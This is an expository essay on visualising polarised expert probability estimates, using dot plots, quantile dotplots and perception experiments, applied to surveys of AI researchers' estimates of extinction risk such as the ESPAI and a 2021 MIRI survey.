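In 1999 the statistician Leland Wilkinson described a way to stack dots in neat columns. The software starts at the lowest answer and puts every answer within one dot's width of it into the same stack, centred over the group. It then goes to the next answer that isn't in a stack yet and repeats the process. On a log-probability axis with a separate place for 0%, the example panel looks like this, with one letter "o" for each person:

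```
                              o
                              o                           o
                  o           o                       o   o   o
o     o           o           o       o   o       o   o   o o o  o
+ //  +-----------+-----------+-----------+-----------+-----------+
0%  0.001%      0.01%        0.1%         1%         10%         100%
```

The plot clearly shows the stack at 0.1%, the crowd from 10% upward, and the three people between them. Dot width matters much as bin width does, although stacks form wherever there are answers instead of between fixed edges. With dots half a power of ten wide, the six people who answered between 20% and 50% would share one stack at about 32%, an answer none of them gave. Dots should therefore be small enough to keep different answers apart.

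### What dots show and where they fail

A histogram bar containing 20% of the answers looks the same whether the sample is 20 people or 2,000. In a dot plot, readers can see that the example panel's tallest stack contains only four people.

The designer can also colour the dots by group. In a dot plot of the Forecasting Research Institute's study, separate colours for the sceptics and the concerned participants would show that the two groups' estimates almost meet, which a chart of their medians would hide.

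Large samples are much harder to draw. Suppose a question gets 1,321 answers, a realistic number for the ESPAI, and a fifth of them are the same, as on the example panel. With dots 2 millimetres wide, the stack for that answer would be about 53 centimetres high. Fitting it into 10 centimetres would require dots less than 0.4 millimetres wide, too small to count. AI Impacts avoids stacks in some of its charts by giving each respondent a thin column.

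Dots can also make isolated respondents too prominent. On a linear axis, the person at 90% has nobody within 40 percentage points below them, while the ten people at 1% or below fall within 2 millimetres. In a strip plot with solid 2-millimetre dots, those ten dots merge into a smudge only about twice as wide as the dot at 90%. Stacking the dots gives everyone the same amount of ink, but the lone dot still stands out because nothing is near it. It could belong to someone with an unusually good argument, or to someone who mistyped, as one of the institute's sceptics did.

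### A chart of AI safety researchers from 2021

In May 2021, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Both asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because of too little technical research on AI safety, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, about 38% of those invited. The sample comes from a small community in 2021, so it can't show what AI safety researchers think today.

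The organizer drew the answers as a scatter plot with one mark per person, putting answers to the first question on the horizontal axis and answers to the second on the vertical axis. Circles stood for technical safety researchers, squares for strategy researchers, diamonds for people who did both, and triangles for people who did neither. Five colours showed where people worked, and black marked those who hadn't given an affiliation.

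The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. The scatter plot also shows how each person's two answers pair up. People who answered 20% to the first question gave answers to the second that included 20%, 40%, 50% and 90%. The person who answered 90% explained that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. A dot plot of the first question alone would have put all these people in one stack.

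Nine of the respondents shared four pairs of answers. The organizer drew their marks on top of each other and listed them in a footnote. This worked because there were few overlaps and most involved marks of different shapes or colours, but it would be impractical for hundreds of people.

One respondent is missing from the chart because they gave ranges, 10% to 50% for the first question and 10% to 90% for the second. A rectangle showing those ranges would cover 32% of the chart if both axes ran from 0% to 100%, and it might have hidden many of the other marks. Drawing only the rectangle's outline, in a thin line, would have been better than leaving the person out. Many others said that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, but they gave single numbers, so their marks look as precise as anyone else's.

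Plotting individuals also makes it easy to check claims about thresholds. The organizer had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would put the first risk above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organizations (58%) did. At least two of the other eight answered exactly 10%, so at least 13 of the 19 put the risk at 10% or more.

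The colours were useful because answers differed between organizations. On the second question, the median was 70% for the MIRI respondents and 26% for those from OpenAI. A similar survey from about the same time found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe caused by AI. MIRI staff were a larger share of the people who gave an affiliation in this survey (about 19%, compared with about 2%), but this explains little of the gap between the surveys. Without the MIRI respondents and the people who gave no affiliation, the median for the second question here was still 26%.

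The same details made respondents easier to identify. Only 27 people gave an affiliation, and there were 20 possible combinations of five employers and four kinds of role, so some people were probably the only ones with their combination. The published results left out names but quoted comments beside each commenter's pair of answers. Readers could look up that pair on the chart and, in many cases, find the commenter's role and employer. A safer design would merge small groups, or show roles and employers on separate charts and leave the exact answers out of the text.

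### The quantile dotplot

A quantile dotplot copes with large samples by drawing a fixed number of dots, each of which stands for an equal share of the answers. The method has three steps:

1. Choose the number of dots, n.
2. For each dot i from 1 to n, find the quantile at (i − 0.5)/n.
3. Put a dot at each of these values and stack the dots by Wilkinson's method.

Subtracting 0.5 places each dot in the middle of its share. With ten dots, the quantiles are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. For the example panel, the dots are at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%, and each stands for two people.

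Both camps are still visible, with three dots from 0.1% up to 1%, one from 1% up to 10%, and four at 10% or above. But the 90% answer has disappeared, and the highest dot is at 50%. The result also depends on how the software calculates quantiles. The 5% and 95% quantiles of 20 answers fall on the boundary between two answers, and this version takes the lower one both times. Taking the higher one would keep the 90% and lose the 0%. R's default method interpolates between the two, which would put the top dot at 52%, an answer nobody gave.

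With 20 dots, the method reproduces the panel exactly. For a large sample, the number of dots determines how big a group can be and still leave no trace. These are the figures for 1,321 respondents:

| Dots | People per dot | Largest group at either end that gets no dot |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 66 | 33 |
| 50 | About 26 | 13 |
| 100 | About 13 | 6 |

If 33 people all answered 99% and nobody answered higher, a 20-dot chart would omit them. In the middle of the range, a group about twice as large can also be omitted if it falls between two of the chosen quantiles. A designer who wants to show small minorities could use more dots or print the number of people above the highest dot.

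Colour is also less useful here, because a dot that stands for 66 people may include members of several groups. Each group could have its own quantile dotplot, but if every plot had 20 dots, the plots would hide the groups' sizes, as violins of equal area do.

Säilynoja and colleagues use quantile dotplots with 100 dots for observed data, which is close to how a survey would use them. They prefer the format in many cases because it needs no bins and can handle long tails. They base this preference on their own experience and a few worked examples, so it is weak evidence of how well other people read the charts.

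### Experiments with buses and sports teams

Most of the evidence on how people read these plots comes from forecasts of uncertain quantities. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dotplot to show when a bus might arrive. The team considered plotting random draws from the forecast, but the dots would differ from one chart to the next, whereas quantiles always give the same dots.

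They tested the format on 541 people, 90% of whom already used a bus-tracking app. Each participant saw four displays of predicted arrival times: a density curve, 20 dots, 100 dots, and 50 thin vertical stripes placed at quantiles. Participants used a slider to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that the bus would arrive within ten minutes.

When the true probability was 50%, estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with the 20-dot chart, about 13 with both the density curve and the 100-dot chart, and 16 with the stripes. According to the paper's abstract, quantile dotplots reduced variance by about 1.15 times compared with density plots, but that figure is the ratio of the standard deviations (95% interval 1.04 to 1.26). The researchers estimated that precision improved by one to three percentage points.

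Kay and colleagues suggest that 20 dots worked better than 100 because people can recognize groups of up to about four objects without counting. With 100 dots, people may have given up counting and judged the area, as they would with a density curve. Stripes did poorly, which is weak evidence against strip plots too, since both make readers judge how crowded the marks are along a line.

People were also more confident with 20 dots, averaging 81 out of 100, compared with 73 for the next-best display. More confident answers tended to be slightly more accurate with 20 dots, but the researchers found no such link for the other displays. However, people rated the density curve more attractive, at 66 out of 100 against 43.

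People who estimate a probability well don't always make a good decision, so in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018), Fernandes, Walls and colleagues paid participants according to their choices. Each of the 408 participants used one of ten displays to decide 40 times when to go to the bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute waiting for the bus. After every choice, they saw when the bus arrived and how much they had earned. The coins determined a bonus of roughly $1 to $2.40.

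The researchers scored each choice by comparing its expected payoff with the best possible one, so luck in a single trial didn't affect the score. People who saw 50 dots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only one predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8 points). Their scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 points, which was 4 points lower than the other group's.

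Reverse cumulative curves, which showed the chance of still catching the bus, performed nearly as well. Fernandes and colleagues note that earlier work had described cumulative curves as difficult for the public, but in this study they led to better decisions than density curves and interval plots.

The results for text depended on which probability it gave. People who read the time by which there was still a 99% chance of catching the bus scored as well, on average, as people who saw 20 dots, although their scores varied more. Text giving the time for an 85% chance was hardly better than a single predicted time. One sentence gives one probability, which may not suit the decision, but readers can find the probability they need on a chart.

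Later experiments confirmed the advantage more clearly for estimates than for decisions. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, showed 622 people forecasts of a fantasy sports team's score with and without a new player. They estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for a better chance of a $3.17 million prize.

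Their estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with 20-dot quantile dotplots, 12.4 with density curves and 14.8 with intervals. But density curves without a marked mean were among the displays that biased decisions least, whether the forecasts were narrow or wide. Dotplots did equally well only when the forecasts were narrow and the chart marked the mean. Many people who estimated poorly still made good decisions.

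Kale and colleagues also asked people how they had used the charts. Of the 442 who gave usable answers, 62% said they looked at how far apart the two distributions were but didn't mention how wide they were. Readers comparing two groups of experts could well do the same. Their impression of the disagreement would then be shaped by the visible distance between the groups, which depends heavily on the scale of the axis.

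Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, tested the link between judgments and decisions. In two experiments with 601 people in total, participants compared options using quantile dotplots, density curves or bars. Some judged which option was best, and others chose one for themselves. The first experiment was inconclusive, perhaps because the task was too easy. In the second, people were somewhat more accurate when choosing than when judging, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They concluded that tests of judgment can't safely stand in for tests of decisions. Kay and colleagues' result about how people read a chart is therefore only weak evidence about how they act on it.

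### Gaps between the dots

Jessica Hullman, a co-author of both bus studies and the sports study, discusses the format's limits in *Subtleties of discretized density plots*. She shows a 20-dot chart with two dots stacked near the right-hand end and asks how likely a value between 13 and 14 is. No dot lies in that range, so a reader who counts dots would answer zero. But the dots near the ends stand for wide stretches of the distribution, so the reader has to spread them out mentally, which is the kind of judgment the format was supposed to make unnecessary.

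One person who tried Hullman's example estimated that the range should get about one and a half dots, but he had forgotten that there were 20 in total and didn't feel like counting them. Hullman considers making the outer dots wider, but readers might then think that those dots carry more probability. Drawing a density curve behind the dots would make readers judge areas again.

This matters even more for a chart of divided experts, because readers would look for gaps. A gap in a dot plot of respondents means that nobody gave those answers, but a gap in a quantile dotplot may contain answers that no dot shows. The ten-dot version of the example panel has no dots between 0.5% and 5%, although one person answered 1%. With 20 dots for 1,321 people, a gap between neighbouring dots could contain about 65 respondents.

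Hullman also worries that people may mistake hypothetical outcomes for real data and overestimate how much data exists. With a survey, readers could make the opposite mistake and assume that 20 dots mean 20 respondents, when the survey had 1,321.

### From chances to experts

In all these experiments, a dot represented a 1-in-n chance of an outcome, whereas in a quantile dotplot of a survey it represents one nth of the experts. Readers count dots the same way in both, so someone who can count the dots to the left of ten minutes can probably count the dots at 10% or more to estimate the share of experts who gave those answers. The estimation results are therefore encouraging for questions about shares of experts.

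Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a demonstration from a charting tool, shows how to use the count to make a decision. A rider who is willing to miss 2 buses in 20 counts two dots from the left of a 20-dot chart and arrives at that time. An official who used the same rule on the example panel would count two dots from the right, reach 50%, and conclude that the true risk has only about a 10% chance of exceeding that. This would make sense only if each of the 20 experts were equally likely to be right, which the chart can't establish.

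People may also confuse the two percentages on a survey chart, which are the probability on the axis and the share of experts shown by the dots. On the bus charts, the dots showed probability and the axis showed minutes. Someone used to reading dots that way might see that three of the 20 experts on the example panel answered 50% or more and report a 15% chance of catastrophe.

The experimental charts were simpler too. Each bus forecast used by Fernandes and colleagues had a single most likely arrival time, and the curves in the sports study were symmetrical with one peak. The axes showed minutes or points on a linear scale. So these results don't show that readers can spot two camps, read a logarithmic axis, or interpret a tall stack at a round number. The test by Correll and colleagues comes closer to testing whether readers can spot two camps, and people missed the gap in a dot plot more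 than half the time.

The experiments also do not show that a quantile dotplot of experts would improve decisions about AI risk. Participants in the 2018 study knew the value of every outcome and learned from 40 rounds of feedback, but an official deciding about a possible extinction has neither advantage. Kay and colleagues gave people a short tutorial before each display. Readers of a survey report will usually have only the caption, so it should make clear whether each dot represents one expert or about 66 of the 1,321 respondents.

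## How readers interpret charts of disagreement

A good caption tells readers what each dot stands for, but they still have to judge how far the experts disagree. Experiments with conflicting or uncertain estimates have found several reading habits that distort this judgment on many kinds of chart. Most of these experiments used weather, wages or invented games, so they apply to surveys of AI risk only by analogy.

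### Sorting answers into two sides

People tend to reduce graded evidence to two sides. *The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) tested this on 1,851 people. When participants summarized conflicting scientific reports, they noticed which side each report supported but misjudged how much weight to give to stronger and weaker results. They made the same mistake when reading common types of chart, and it affected their decisions about health, money and public policy. *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* (Association for Psychological Science), which describes six studies, reports that people ignore how far each value lies from "an explicit or inferred midpoint". Fisher and Keil suspect that a general mental shortcut causes the bias (Medical Xpress, 2018), so changing the chart may not remove it.

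How readers interpret a chart of probabilities depends a lot on which midpoint they infer. Suppose they use the centre of the axis. On a linear axis, the centre is 50%, and the example panel has 17 people below it, two exactly on it and one above, so the panel looks close to agreeing that catastrophe is unlikely. On a log-probability axis from 0.001% to 100%, the centre is about 0.32%, with eight people below it and 12 above, so the same panel looks divided and leans towards worry. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers use the centre of the axis this way.

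A line drawn at a decision threshold could have a similar effect. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020) explain in their review chapter *Uncertainty Visualization* that readers turn visible boundaries into categories. When a map outlines the likely location of a natural disaster, people treat the area inside the line as dangerous and places just outside it as safe. A line at 1% helps an official count the experts who would support a safeguard, but it may also make an expert at 0.5% seem to agree with one at 0.001% and disagree with one at 1%.

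### What people assume inside a range

Published charts often show a range instead of separate estimates. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examined 57 charts of forecasts and projections and found that 48 showed uncertainty. Of these, 60% used prediction intervals and 29% compared several models or scenarios. A reader who sees only an interval has to guess how the values are distributed inside it.

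*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people interpret numerical ranges, which found substantial variation in the distributions people imagined. People made similar assumptions whether the range described an outcome or a probability, which makes the result more relevant to surveys of AI risk than most in this field.

Being good with numbers helps only partly. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more likely to assume that values were spread about evenly across the interval. *Seeing What You Want to See* found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews also affected the distribution they imagined inside an ambiguous range, even after the researchers controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence. The effect was weaker when people were told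 clearly what the range meant.

The middle half of the example panel runs from 0.1% to 20%. Twelve people answered within that range, counting its ends, and seven of them gave exactly 0.1% or 20%. A reader who sees only the range and imagines a bell curve on a linear axis will place most of those experts near 10%, and one who imagines an even spread will place half of them above 10%. Someone already worried about AI might imagine most of them near 20%, and someone relaxed about it, near 0.1%. A note saying that most answers lie near the ends of the range would correct all four readers.

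### Standard errors mistaken for the spread of answers

Some bars and bands, like the confidence band on the ESPAI timeline charts, are based on the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. They don't show the spread of the answers themselves.

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested whether readers notice the difference. They recruited 2,400 people online for an invented game in which two players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, against 100 metres for the standard one. The distances for both boulders had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

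Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals, with bars extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of each mean. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, with bars extending 1.96 standard deviations. The charts used 1,000 slides for each boulder, so the prediction intervals were about 32 times as long as the confidence intervals. The main analysis included the 1,743 people who passed an attention check. The table gives the averages for those of them whose caption described only the interval on their chart.

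| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Most they would pay to rent it, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The price benchmark is the average gain from renting the boulder, so a cautious or adventurous player might reasonably pay a different amount. But the chance of winning has a correct answer, and people who saw confidence intervals overestimated it by 29 percentage points. Describing both intervals in the caption reduced the differences between the groups but didn't remove them, and the two groups would still pay 72 and 54 Ice Dollars.

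In a second experiment with 1,830 people after exclusions, participants placed 100 balls in 20 bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end. For the same pair of boulders, those who had seen confidence intervals imagined slides with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3. Those who had seen prediction intervals imagined about 17.5. Hofman and colleagues also drew the confidence intervals on a longer axis with room for individual slides. People who saw this version would pay an average of 70 Ice Dollars instead of 88, but they still greatly underestimated the variation between slides.

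The ESPAI timeline charts already have room for every individual forecast, but the boulder experiment suggests that including them won't stop readers from misreading the confidence band. Publishing for specialists won't help much either. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments on the same confusion and found that even experts make the mistake.

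### Merging sources that disagree

When two sources conflict, readers may want to merge them into one estimate. *Uncertainty Visualization Influences how Humans Aggregate Discrepant Information* (2018) studied how people do this with sensor readings, such as when a cyclist's phone and a sensor on the bicycle wheel report different distances for the same ride. The way a display showed the uncertainty in each measurement influenced how people combined the measurements.

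*Where Are You?* used a similar problem, in which two phones place the user in different locations, each marked with a circle whose size shows how uncertain that location is. People without training understood uncertainty intuitively, but no display was best for every task.

With sensors, statistics provides a standard for judging the answers. If the two measurements are x₁ and x₂, with independent errors that have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best combined estimate is

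(x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

If the phone measures 10 kilometres with a standard deviation of 1, and the wheel measures 12 with a standard deviation of 2, the combined estimate is 10.4 kilometres, because the phone is more precise and gets four times the weight.

Applying this rule to two camps of experts would be a mistake, because it would favour the camp whose members agree more closely. They may agree because they trained together or read the same arguments. Their errors would then be far from independent, and the narrow spread would be little evidence of their accuracy.

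If a reader merged the camps by eye, the result would also depend on the axis. The point halfway between 0.1% and 20% is about 10% on a linear axis and 1.4% on a log-probability axis. The sensor studies show that people can combine conflicting measurements, but they don't show whether people would try to merge the estimates of opposing experts.

### How many forecasts to show

Charts of COVID-19 forecasts raised the question of how many separate predictions a reader can use. *Striking a Balance* (2024), by a team that included Lace Padilla, cites an earlier study that recommended six to nine. The 2024 study compared eight designs in two experiments, with 695 and 389 participants. The designs ranged from a chart of every forecast to a single band around the average, and a control chart showed only the average.

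The forecasts were real predictions of COVID-19 deaths in the United States, but participants were told only that they were about "a type of disease". Each of the five sets contained 24 to 44 forecasts. Participants predicted what would happen, then saw the outcome and rated how surprised they were. They also reported how much they trusted the chart and how much effort it took to use.

One design sorted the forecasts into eight clusters by their predictions for the final date, then showed only one forecast line from each. People who saw this design predicted the outcomes more accurately and were less surprised by them. However, readers may place more trust in the more heavily summarized charts, and no design was best on all 14 measures. The researchers added the eight-line design to the first experiment seven weeks after the others, so its participants weren't randomly assigned alongside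 the rest.

The method would need changing for a survey of experts. It gives every cluster one line, so a view held by 600 people would look as common as a view held by one. This may be acceptable when each line is a scenario to consider, but a chart of respondents has to show how many people hold each view.

Trust is also a doubtful measure of a chart's quality, since readers could trust a display because it hides a disagreement they would want to see. Still, designers may not have to choose between trust and openness. In a series of experiments described by the University of Cambridge, including one on the BBC News website, numerical ranges helped people understand uncertainty without reducing their trust in the data. But *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* notes that other studies found greater trust in simple displays with one clear pattern.

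### Bands and separate lines

*Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of whether readers can see two camps. It analysed answers from 440 US residents who saw temperature projections up to 2099. Each person saw either a median line with one or two shaded bands, or separate lines for nine or 22 forecasts. The forecasts followed one of four patterns: a bell curve, an even spread, two clusters, or the actual output of 22 climate models.

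Participants first chose the picture that best matched the overall pattern. For all four patterns, people who saw 22 lines did better than those who saw bands. The biggest difference was for evenly spread forecasts, where 22 lines raised the estimated chance of a correct answer by 64 percentage points compared with the two-band chart (95% interval 43 to 81). People who saw the two-band chart were more likely to say that forecasts followed a bell curve when they didn't.

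The advantage of lines may be smaller than it looks. The answer options were themselves charts of separate lines, so people who had seen lines could match one picture to another, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. When the forecasts did follow a bell curve, people who saw bands were also less likely to recognize it than people who saw lines. Assuming a bell curve would have led them to the right answer, so they may instead have had too little information and guessed.

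Another question asked only about 2099, with strips of dots as the answer options. This is closer to reading a survey chart, because it concerns how forecasts are distributed at one moment. When the forecasts formed two clusters, participants still appeared to do better with 22 lines than with bands, but the difference could have been due to chance. With nine lines, they did an estimated two to five points worse than with bands, again with wide uncertainty. The uncertainty is partly due to the sample size, which was only about 30 participants for each combination of chart and pattern. The study therefore gives good evidence that separate forecasts show the general pattern better than bands do, but weak evidence that they help people spot two camps.

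Participants also had to choose a realistic upper limit for the temperature. Those who saw bands chose the lower of the two options more often, apparently treating the edge of the shading as the limit of what was plausible. Adamczewski's shaded band for full automation by 2048 ends at 60%, although a quarter of the fitted curves are higher. Someone who read this band the same way could conclude that no expert goes much above 60%.

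The second experiment, with 796 people in the analysis, made lines thinner or fainter if few other forecasts were nearby. This mostly didn't affect how well people recognized the pattern. But when the most extreme lines were faint, people tended to choose a lower limit. In one condition with two clusters, the chance of choosing the higher option fell by an estimated 23 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 43). Only 2% of participants said they couldn't see the two faintest lines, so most people who discounted those lines had probably seen them. In a strip plot with translucent dots, a lone respondent's dot is always among the faintest, so readers may discount that person's view too.

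A chart can also combine a band with individual forecasts. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes predictions that were usually presented to governments as bands. It reports that adding a few randomly chosen forecasts helped prevent readers from mistaking the edges of a band for a predicted course of the epidemic. This finding comes from conversations with people who used the reports, not a formal test, but it supports the thin lines on the ESPAI charts.

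### People and group averages

A chart that shows only each group's average can affect what readers think of the people in those groups. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, showed US participants charts of unequal outcomes between groups, such as wages for restaurant staff, household income or life expectancy. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with possible explanations, none of which the charts supported. Some explanations were personal, such as that one group "likely works harder", and others were external, such as that it works in more expensive restaurants.

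| Experiment | People | Chart that hid or understated variation | Compared with | Extra agreement with personal explanations, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 329 | Bars for averages | One dot per person | 7.1 |
| 2 | 434 | One dot per average | Prediction intervals | 7.3 |
| 2 | 434 | One dot per average | One dot per person | 5.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | 281 | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | 5.1 |

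People agreed more with personal explanations when the chart hid the variation within each group. The effects were all in the same direction but small, at most about a third of a standard deviation. The choice of chart did not significantly affect agreement with external explanations, which people preferred overall. A fourth experiment, with 266 people, found no difference between charts with equal and unequal numbers of dots in each group.

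A chart showing only the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups might lead readers to similar explanations. They could decide that the sceptics are complacent or that the concerned group is anxious by nature, even though members of both groups have given detailed arguments. The comparison with Holder and Xiong is loose, however. Experts choose their fields, and the organizers chose these participants for their views, so the members of each group do share something that affects their answers.

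### Exaggerated division and false agreement

Showing experts' camps on a chart might make readers see more division than there is, while hiding them might make readers see agreement that doesn't exist. There is more evidence for the second risk, from the bands in the climate experiment and the confidence intervals in the boulder game. A median shown alone gives readers even less information about disagreement than bands or intervals do.

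The evidence that showing camps makes readers overestimate division is mostly indirect. The binary bias suggests that readers will sort moderate answers into one side or the other, and so forget that three people in the example panel answered between 0.1% and 10%. But in the experiment by Correll and colleagues, viewers often missed the gaps, so readers may range from those who never notice the camps to those who notice little else.

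The two mistakes can also occur together on a chart of group averages. A reader who underestimates the variation within each group will think that its members agree more, and that the groups overlap less, than they do. The whole panel then looks more polarized than it is, even if the reader gets both averages right.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment has shown readers a polarized set of expert probabilities on a logarithmic axis and asked what they saw. The climate study showed readers two clusters of lines, but the lines came from computer models and the axis was in degrees. The earlier studies of logarithmic scales and quantile dotplots didn't show expert opinions.

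A suitable experiment could use four panels from above, each with 20 people and a median of 3%. The last is the single-peaked panel with the same box plot as the example panel.

| | Agreeing | Evenly spread | Example panel | Single peak, same box plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people at least tenfold apart | 0% | 44% | 71% | 66% |
| Pairs at least 10 percentage points apart | 0% | 48% | 58% | 55% |
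| People from 1% up to 10% | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

(An answer of 0% counts as at least tenfold from every other answer.)

Each participant would see all four panels in random order, drawn in the same format and on the same type of axis. Four formats (a median with the middle half marked, a density curve, a cumulative plot and a dot plot) on linear and log-probability axes would make eight groups. If the formats differed by 0.3 standard deviations, similar to the larger effects in Holder and Xiong's study, each group would need about 175 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 1,400 in total. Policy officials would be harder to recruit, but even a small separate sample would be useful, since these charts are partly for them.

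For each panel, participants would estimate the three quantities in the table. They would type numbers, so that no answer option resembled one of the charts. For the first two quantities, estimates that were too high would mean that readers exaggerated the division, and low ones that they saw false agreement. The questions would ask about both ratios and percentage points to avoid favouring one axis.

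The third quantity tests whether readers notice camps. The last two panels are almost equally spread out, but the example panel has fewer people in the middle, so a reader who notices this should give a lower number for it. With only 20 people in each panel, the difference is small. It would be sensible to repeat the test with 200 people in each panel and the same proportions, which would put 20 in the middle of the example panel and 50 in the middle of the other.

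Another version could test the binary bias directly by colouring the dots. One group of participants would see the example panel in a single colour, and another would see the same dots with those below 3% in blue and those above 3% in orange. If the second group gave higher estimates of how many pairs of experts were far apart, the colours would have made the panel look more divided than it is.

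## How the AI Impacts surveys displayed extinction risk

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence about real charts is what they show and how journalists report them. The ESPAI offers plenty of both. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research organization that runs the survey, has presented its extinction results in three ways: bars for medians and means, charts with one column for each respondent, and sentences giving the share of respondents who put the risk at or above a given probability.

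The results come from two kinds of question. The five-outcome question asks people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other kind asks directly for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 this question came in three versions, and each person got one of them at random. Grace and colleagues report these results for that year:

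| Question | People | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome (five-outcome question) | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances (general question) | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third question got slightly higher answers than the second, though it should have got lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference between 47% and 51% could be due to chance, but it was enough to double the median.

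### Bars for medians and means

For the three extinction questions, Grace and colleagues draw one set of bars for the medians and another for the means, with error bars showing the standard error. The general question had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23.0 points. Dividing 23.0 by the square root of 1,321 gives a standard error of about 0.63 points, so the error bar on the mean is about 1.3 points long from end to end.

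The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The axis for the means goes up to 25%, and if it were 10 centimetres long, the error bar would be 5 millimetres long. A line showing the middle 90% would be 28 centimetres long and run off the page. The experiment with the sliding boulders suggests that many readers will mistake the error bar for the range of opinion. Like the confidence band on the timeline charts, the error bar depends on the sample size. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so if the answers were equally spread in both years, the 2023 error bar would be a third as long as the 2022 one.

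The bars for medians and means have different scales, and the median axis stops at 10%. A median of 5% therefore reaches about halfway across its panel, while a mean of 16.2%, more than three times as large, reaches about two-thirds of the way across its own. The median axis is marked 0%, 3%, 5%, 8% and 10%, probably because the software rounded 2.5% and 7.5%.

The bars for the medians have a less obvious flaw: because people give round answers, a small shift in responses can move the median a lot. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question answered 10% or more. If another 3%, about 40 people, had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. In a sample of 149 people from the same population, the median would be 10% or more about 23% of the time by chance.

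The median is much less likely to fall. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies to criticisms of it and works through a worst case in which the least worried 5% of people left the survey early and the next 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be what now looks like the 45% quantile, which is still 5%.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organizers invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, got 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. A bar showing the median would be twice as long as in 2023, while a bar showing the mean would be only 13% longer.

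The shares suggest a modest change too. In 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%. The same calculation for 2023, combining the three groups in the table, gives about 46.5%. The rise in the mean is harder to judge without knowing how many people were asked the general question. If half of the 1,489 were, the same share as in 2023, and the answers were as spread out as before, the rise is about twice its standard error, near the limit of what chance could explain. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but these figures don't suggest that their worry doubled.

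The choice between median and mean matters just as much when comparing groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a version of the general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. If we take the median as 50%, the audience's median was ten times that of the 2023 researchers, while its mean was three times theirs. The study reports both, so readers can see how much the comparison depends on that choice.

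### One column for each respondent

The bars don't show individual answers, but AI Impacts has charted these for the five-outcome question. Each respondent has a thin column of the same height, divided into five coloured bands, one for each outcome. The height of each band shows the probability the respondent gave to that outcome.

Because the columns are all the same size, the share of the chart in each colour equals the mean probability of that outcome. The colour for "extremely bad" would cover 14% of a chart of the 2022 answers and 9% of one for 2023.

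In a 2023 blog post, Grace plotted the answers from the 2016 and 2022 surveys with one column per person, sorted by the probability they gave to the worst outcome. The edge of the band for that outcome is therefore a cumulative plot turned on its side. Its height at the middle column is the median, and the share of columns where it reaches 10% is the share of people who gave at least 10%. A long level stretch means that many people gave the same answer, and a sudden jump means that nobody gave an answer in between.

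The example panel looks like this in the same format, with one column per person and one mark for every full ten percentage points. The other four outcomes would fill the empty space.

```
100% |
 90% | #
 80% | #
 70% | #
 60% | #
 50% | # # #
 40% | # # #
 30% | # # # #
 20% | # # # # # # #
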